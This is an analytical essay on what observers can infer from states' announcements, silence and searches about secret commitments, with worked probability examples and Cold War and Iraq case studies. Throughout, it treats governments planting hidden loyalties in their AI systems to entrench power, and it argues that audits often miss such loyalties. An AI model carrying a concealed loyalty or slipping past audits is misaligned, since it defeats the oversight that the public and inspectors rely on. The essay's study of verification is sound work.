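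## What outsiders can infer from silence, announcements and searches

Journalists, voters and foreign governments can rarely read a state's launch procedures or examine its AI systems. They must infer its commitments from what its government announces, what it doesn't mention, and what they can find by searching. How much they can learn this way depends on the kind of commitment.

### Four kinds of commitment

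To predict what the maker of a self-enforcing commitment will disclose, it helps to know whether the commitment works by being believed and whether others could defeat it if they knew about it.

| Does it work through belief? | Could others defeat it if they knew? | Example | What its maker is likely to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Kahn's doomsday machine, deep underground | Its existence, trigger and effect, with evidence |
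| Yes | Yes | A missile submarine, which an enemy could sink if it knew the position | Its existence and roughly what would trigger its use, but not its position |
| No | Yes | A secret loyalty in a government's AI systems | Nothing, at least until opponents can no longer remove it |
| No | No | A dead grandmother's trust that forbids the sale of the house | Whatever the law or convenience requires |

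The owner of Kahn's machine would lose little by describing it. Slantchev (2014) says in *National Security Strategy* that the owner would also have to show that the machine is in place and that the owner cannot change it, so observers should expect some evidence as well as an announcement. They may get neither if the deterrent is a clandestine capability, because proof would ruin it.

The ruler with the secretly loyal AI systems has to keep quiet, but the grandmother doesn't need to hide her trust because her grandchildren can't break it. Outsiders will hear of the trust if the law requires someone to register it or if somebody mentions it.

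The meaning of silence also depends on who has to know about a commitment for it to work. If thousands of officials enforce a rule, the public will learn of it too. But if the Soviets built Perimeter to calm their own leaders, it could work without the Americans knowing about it, so the Americans had no reason to expect an announcement.

### What silence is worth

To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose observers are watching 1,000 countries, 100 of which have an automatic device for retaliation. Before any announcements, each country has a 10% chance of having the device. Then 90 of the countries with devices announce them, and 45 of the 900 without (5%) bluff by claiming to have one.

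The observers have heard 135 announcements, and 90 of them are true, so an announcement raises the chance that a country has a device from 10% to about 67%. The other 865 countries have said nothing, and 10 of them are armed, so silence lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

Now suppose that 100 out of 1,000 governments have entrenched themselves by giving their AI systems a hidden loyalty. Five admit it and 95 keep quiet. No government falsely claims to have done this, so the other 900 are silent too. Of the 995 silent governments, 95 have entrenched themselves, so a government's silence lowers the chance that it is entrenched only from 10% to about 9.5%.

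The observers then run a search that finds 30% of real cases and raises no false alarms. It exposes 28 or 29 of the 95 entrenched governments. The chance that a given remaining government has entrenched itself is still about 6.9%. That is roughly six times the chance that a silent country has a retaliatory device, even though nobody searched for the devices.

(A regime that falsely claimed a lock-in to discourage rebels would count here as bluffing about a deterrent.)

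### Which numbers matter most

How much to trust an announcement depends mainly on how common bluffing is. If 1% of unarmed countries bluffed instead of 5%, an announcement would be true about 91% of the time. If 20% bluffed, it would be true only a third of the time. A target can also be too sceptical. Slantchev points out that a leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that Congress constrains an American president.

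The chance that a silent country is armed depends heavily on how often armed countries announce their devices, and barely on how often unarmed countries bluff. If only half of the armed countries announced, a silent country would have a 5.5% chance of being armed instead of 1.2%.

With entrenchment, the share of guilty parties who keep quiet hardly matters. If 80% did so instead of 95%, the chance of a hidden commitment after silence would be 8.2%. The quality of the search matters much more. A single search would have to find about 89% of real cases to lower the chance to 1.2%, the figure for deterrents after silence alone. Six independent searches that each found 30% of cases could also do it. But six teams of auditors who could only question an AI model would probably all miss the same loyalties.

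I have also assumed that the search never flags an innocent government. If it flagged 5% of them, it would flag 45 innocent governments along with 28 or 29 guilty ones, so only about 39% of the flagged governments would be guilty.

The starting probability affects all these results, and it is probably the number observers know least about. If 1% of governments have entrenched themselves, the chance that a government has done so is still about 0.7% after it stays silent and a search finds nothing. If half have, the chance is still about 40%. Two people who disagree about how common secret entrenchment is will therefore still disagree after a weak search finds nothing.

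### Two opposite errors

Observers who believed every announcement and took every silence to mean there was nothing to reveal would overcount deterrents and undercount entrenchment. They would wrongly conclude that 45 unarmed countries had devices, and they would miss 10 real devices. With entrenchment, they would make no false accusations but would miss 95 real cases.

Bluffing about deterrents is tempting because the target doesn't have to be convinced. In the attack example, a chance of about 9% was enough. If all 900 unarmed countries falsely announced devices, 90 of the 990 announcements would be true, which is still about 9%, so an attacker who was sure that real devices worked would be undecided. If bluffing is rare, it is probably because governments fear exposure, or fear that a boast will make their enemies build more weapons, rather than because bluffs wouldn't deter anyone.

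Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took both risks. In August 1957 the Soviet Union truthfully announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev declared that the country had organised the mass production of such missiles. This was far from true, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified documents on the supposed "missile gap". The missile was unwieldy and needed an enormous amount of ground equipment, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site.

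In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted as fact that the Soviets had begun mass-producing missiles. A national estimate the next year gave several forecasts of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961, all of them too high. The US Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger threat, expected about 200 missiles, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure lay in between.

To correct the error, the Americans had to photograph every place where a launch site could be, because finding a few empty fields did not rule out missiles elsewhere. Their first successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that very few missiles were operational. The official estimate fell that September, more than two and a half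 years after Khrushchev's boast. By then the United States had more of these missiles than the Soviet Union, and it had started or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes in response to the early Soviet successes.

Khrushchev was exaggerating a capability, which isn't quite the same as inventing a commitment, but he also seemed to claim that the Soviets had an automatic deterrent. In June 1959 he told Averell Harriman, a former governor of New York, that if the Americans started a war over Berlin, "we may die but the rockets will fly automatically." The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reproduces notes of the conversation, and Harriman published his own account in *Life* a few weeks later.

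Khrushchev may have meant only that his generals would know what to do. If he meant the statement literally, it was almost certainly untrue, since even the idea of Perimeter seems to date from the 1970s. In that case, the Soviets announced an automatic system they didn't have, then kept quiet in the 1980s when they had something close to one. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Horelick and Rush (1965) studied Soviet policy under Khrushchev as an attempt at deception and compared the military action Soviet leaders threatened with what they could have done.

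### The commitments that historians know about

Counting historical cases is a poor way to test these ideas because the record leaves out many secret commitments. Suppose governments have made 100 deterrent commitments and 100 entrenching ones, and announced 90 of the former and 5 of the latter. If historians later discover 30% of the unannounced commitments of each kind, they will know of 93 deterrent commitments and only 33 or 34 entrenching ones. Someone relying on these known cases would conclude that deterrent commitments are almost three times as common as entrenching ones, and that governments usually announce their commitments.

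The secret commitments that come to light are also unusual. Historians know about Perimeter largely because the Soviet Union collapsed and its officers began to talk. They know about South Africa's nuclear weapons because the government decided in 1989 to dismantle its covert programme and later opened it to inspection. *Why We Know Iraq is Lying* (Rice, 2003) reports that the government gave international inspectors thousands of documents and complete access to its nuclear facilities and the people who had worked there. If a government had kept both its weapons and its secret, its programme would be missing from the list of known cases.

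Mihalka wrote *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* during the Cold War, when there was little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims, so he had to infer them from what Soviet leaders said, did and prepared for. Much more information was available about Nazi Germany, because its enemies had defeated it and captured its files. A regime that succeeded in entrenching itself could keep its files closed.

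The lack of well-documented secret lock-ins is therefore weak evidence that nobody has achieved one, but it isn't evidence that somebody has. The record would look much the same if nobody had ever tried. For the same reason, the cases of Perimeter and the Chilean copper law can show how secrets come out, but not how often.

### Traces left by accident

Some projects are very hard to hide, so observers don't depend entirely on what a government tells them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares the weapons that the great powers tried to limit between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The powers therefore agreed to limit large warships without inspections. The British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about a new battleship "from one source or another".

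No such agreement covered aircraft. A factory that made passenger planes could switch to making bombers, and an air force could use civilian planes in a war. Foreign governments could see the factories but could not tell what their owners would do with them. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison between producing nuclear material and turning it into a weapon. The production plants are large, slow and few, whereas weapons work is small-scale and a government can pass it off as testing ordinary explosives.

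A secret loyalty in an AI model must be one of the hardest things for outsiders to find, because a model that has one need be no bigger than a model without one, and engineers can train both in the same building. Analysts could settle the missile gap with satellite photographs because they had learned to recognise a missile site, but they might find every data centre in a country today without learning whom its AI systems serve.

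People often see the physical evidence of a commitment and misread it. The Americans tracked the 1984 test of Perimeter without recognising what it was. Journalists who analysed procurement documents in 2026 could tell more about how much steel and cable went into a mountain in the Urals than about what had changed there. Even troop movements can be ambiguous. A government may call up its reserves because it intends to fight or because it hopes that showing them will make fighting unnecessary, and Slantchev notes in *Military Threats* that the two can look alike from outside.

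Insiders like Penkovsky are useful because they can explain what a thing is for, but outsiders can't count on finding one. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman report that these were discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

### Would an innocent government prove its innocence?

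One might object that silence is more suspicious than this suggests, because a government with nothing to hide could let inspectors in, so one that refuses must be hiding something.

Economists call a precise version of this argument *unraveling*. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, explain it with businesses that can choose whether to reveal their quality. If restaurants can choose whether to post their hygiene grades, customers can't tell apart the ones that don't, so they treat them all the same. The cleanest of these restaurants would do better by posting its grade. Once it does, the next cleanest has the same reason to post, and so on, until only the dirtiest is left. Customers can then safely assume the worst about any restaurant that posts nothing.

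Jin and colleagues tested what 324 people inferred from silence. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of the players with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 withheld it. Withholding it raised their earnings because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Guessers became suspicious enough only in the version where they learned the true number after every round, feedback that people who watch governments almost never get.

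People can be too trusting when another party stays silent, even if that party could easily have proved its case. But the argument that silence is damning holds only when such proof is possible and easy to provide.

Of the 1,000 governments in the earlier example, 95 have secretly entrenched themselves and 900 are innocent. If 90% of the innocent ones prove their innocence, 90 of them remain under suspicion along with the 95 guilty ones. A government that has proved nothing is then about 51% likely to be guilty, so its failure to prove its innocence is strong evidence against it. If only 10% of the innocent ones are able and willing to prove it, 810 remain under suspicion, and the chance of guilt is about 10.5%, hardly more than at the start.

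Proof may be impossible because the innocent party has to show that something doesn't exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme in the research, which is that unraveling fails when nobody knows how much evidence a party has and the party can't prove that it has none. A government can't post proof that it has no secret loyalty to hide, the way a restaurant can post a certificate. The best it can offer today is a clean audit, which a disloyal system might also pass.

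Proof can also go out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold exact observations of something that keeps changing. Those with fresh observations pay to certify them, while those with old ones don't, because a small difference in age barely changes what an old observation is worth. Last year's audit would similarly be out of date if a government retrained its AI systems every month.

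Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat a lack of evidence as an infinitely high cost of disclosure, and assume that only the party itself knows its cost. An observer then can't tell whether a silent party has bad news or a high cost of disclosure. But they also show that if very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that everyone may disclose despite the cost.

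Iraq did not prove its innocence in 2003, even though its silence looked incriminating. That January, Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, argued that countries that really disarm lead inspectors to their weapons sites and answer questions before anyone asks. South Africa had done so, she said, but Iraq was obstructing inspectors, which made it "a nation with something to hide." She had other evidence, including gaps in Iraq's weapons declaration and 12 undeclared chemical warheads. The United States invaded two months later, but Iraq had no active weapons programme.

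Coe and Vaynman think Saddam refused full inspections because they might have got him killed. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors would have needed to search the palaces where he lived and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding weapons and for protecting him. He was hiding information about how to reach him, but American officials mostly took his refusal as evidence of weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that he was instead protecting himself.

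Accounts of Saddam's behaviour differ. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that he deliberately obscured the truth to deter Iran and rebellious Iraqis. If so, bluffing to one audience ruined his credibility with another. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, emphasises that both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that other countries would lift their sanctions on Iraq. She also describes a leadership that had trouble controlling its own subordinates. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of her talk, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, yet officials went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them to cooperate fully in 1995. Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, it also had no inspectors who could vouch for it.

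On any of these accounts, Iraq's silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. Silence becomes stronger evidence when someone makes proof easier to give. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories either. The negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. A government that refused such a check would have had much less excuse.

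Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. An independent auditor might do the same for a government's AI systems. A government that refused the audit would look bad, but accepting it would prove little unless the audit was good at finding hidden loyalties. If the audit finds only 30% of them, a ruler who has planted one still has a 70% chance of passing.
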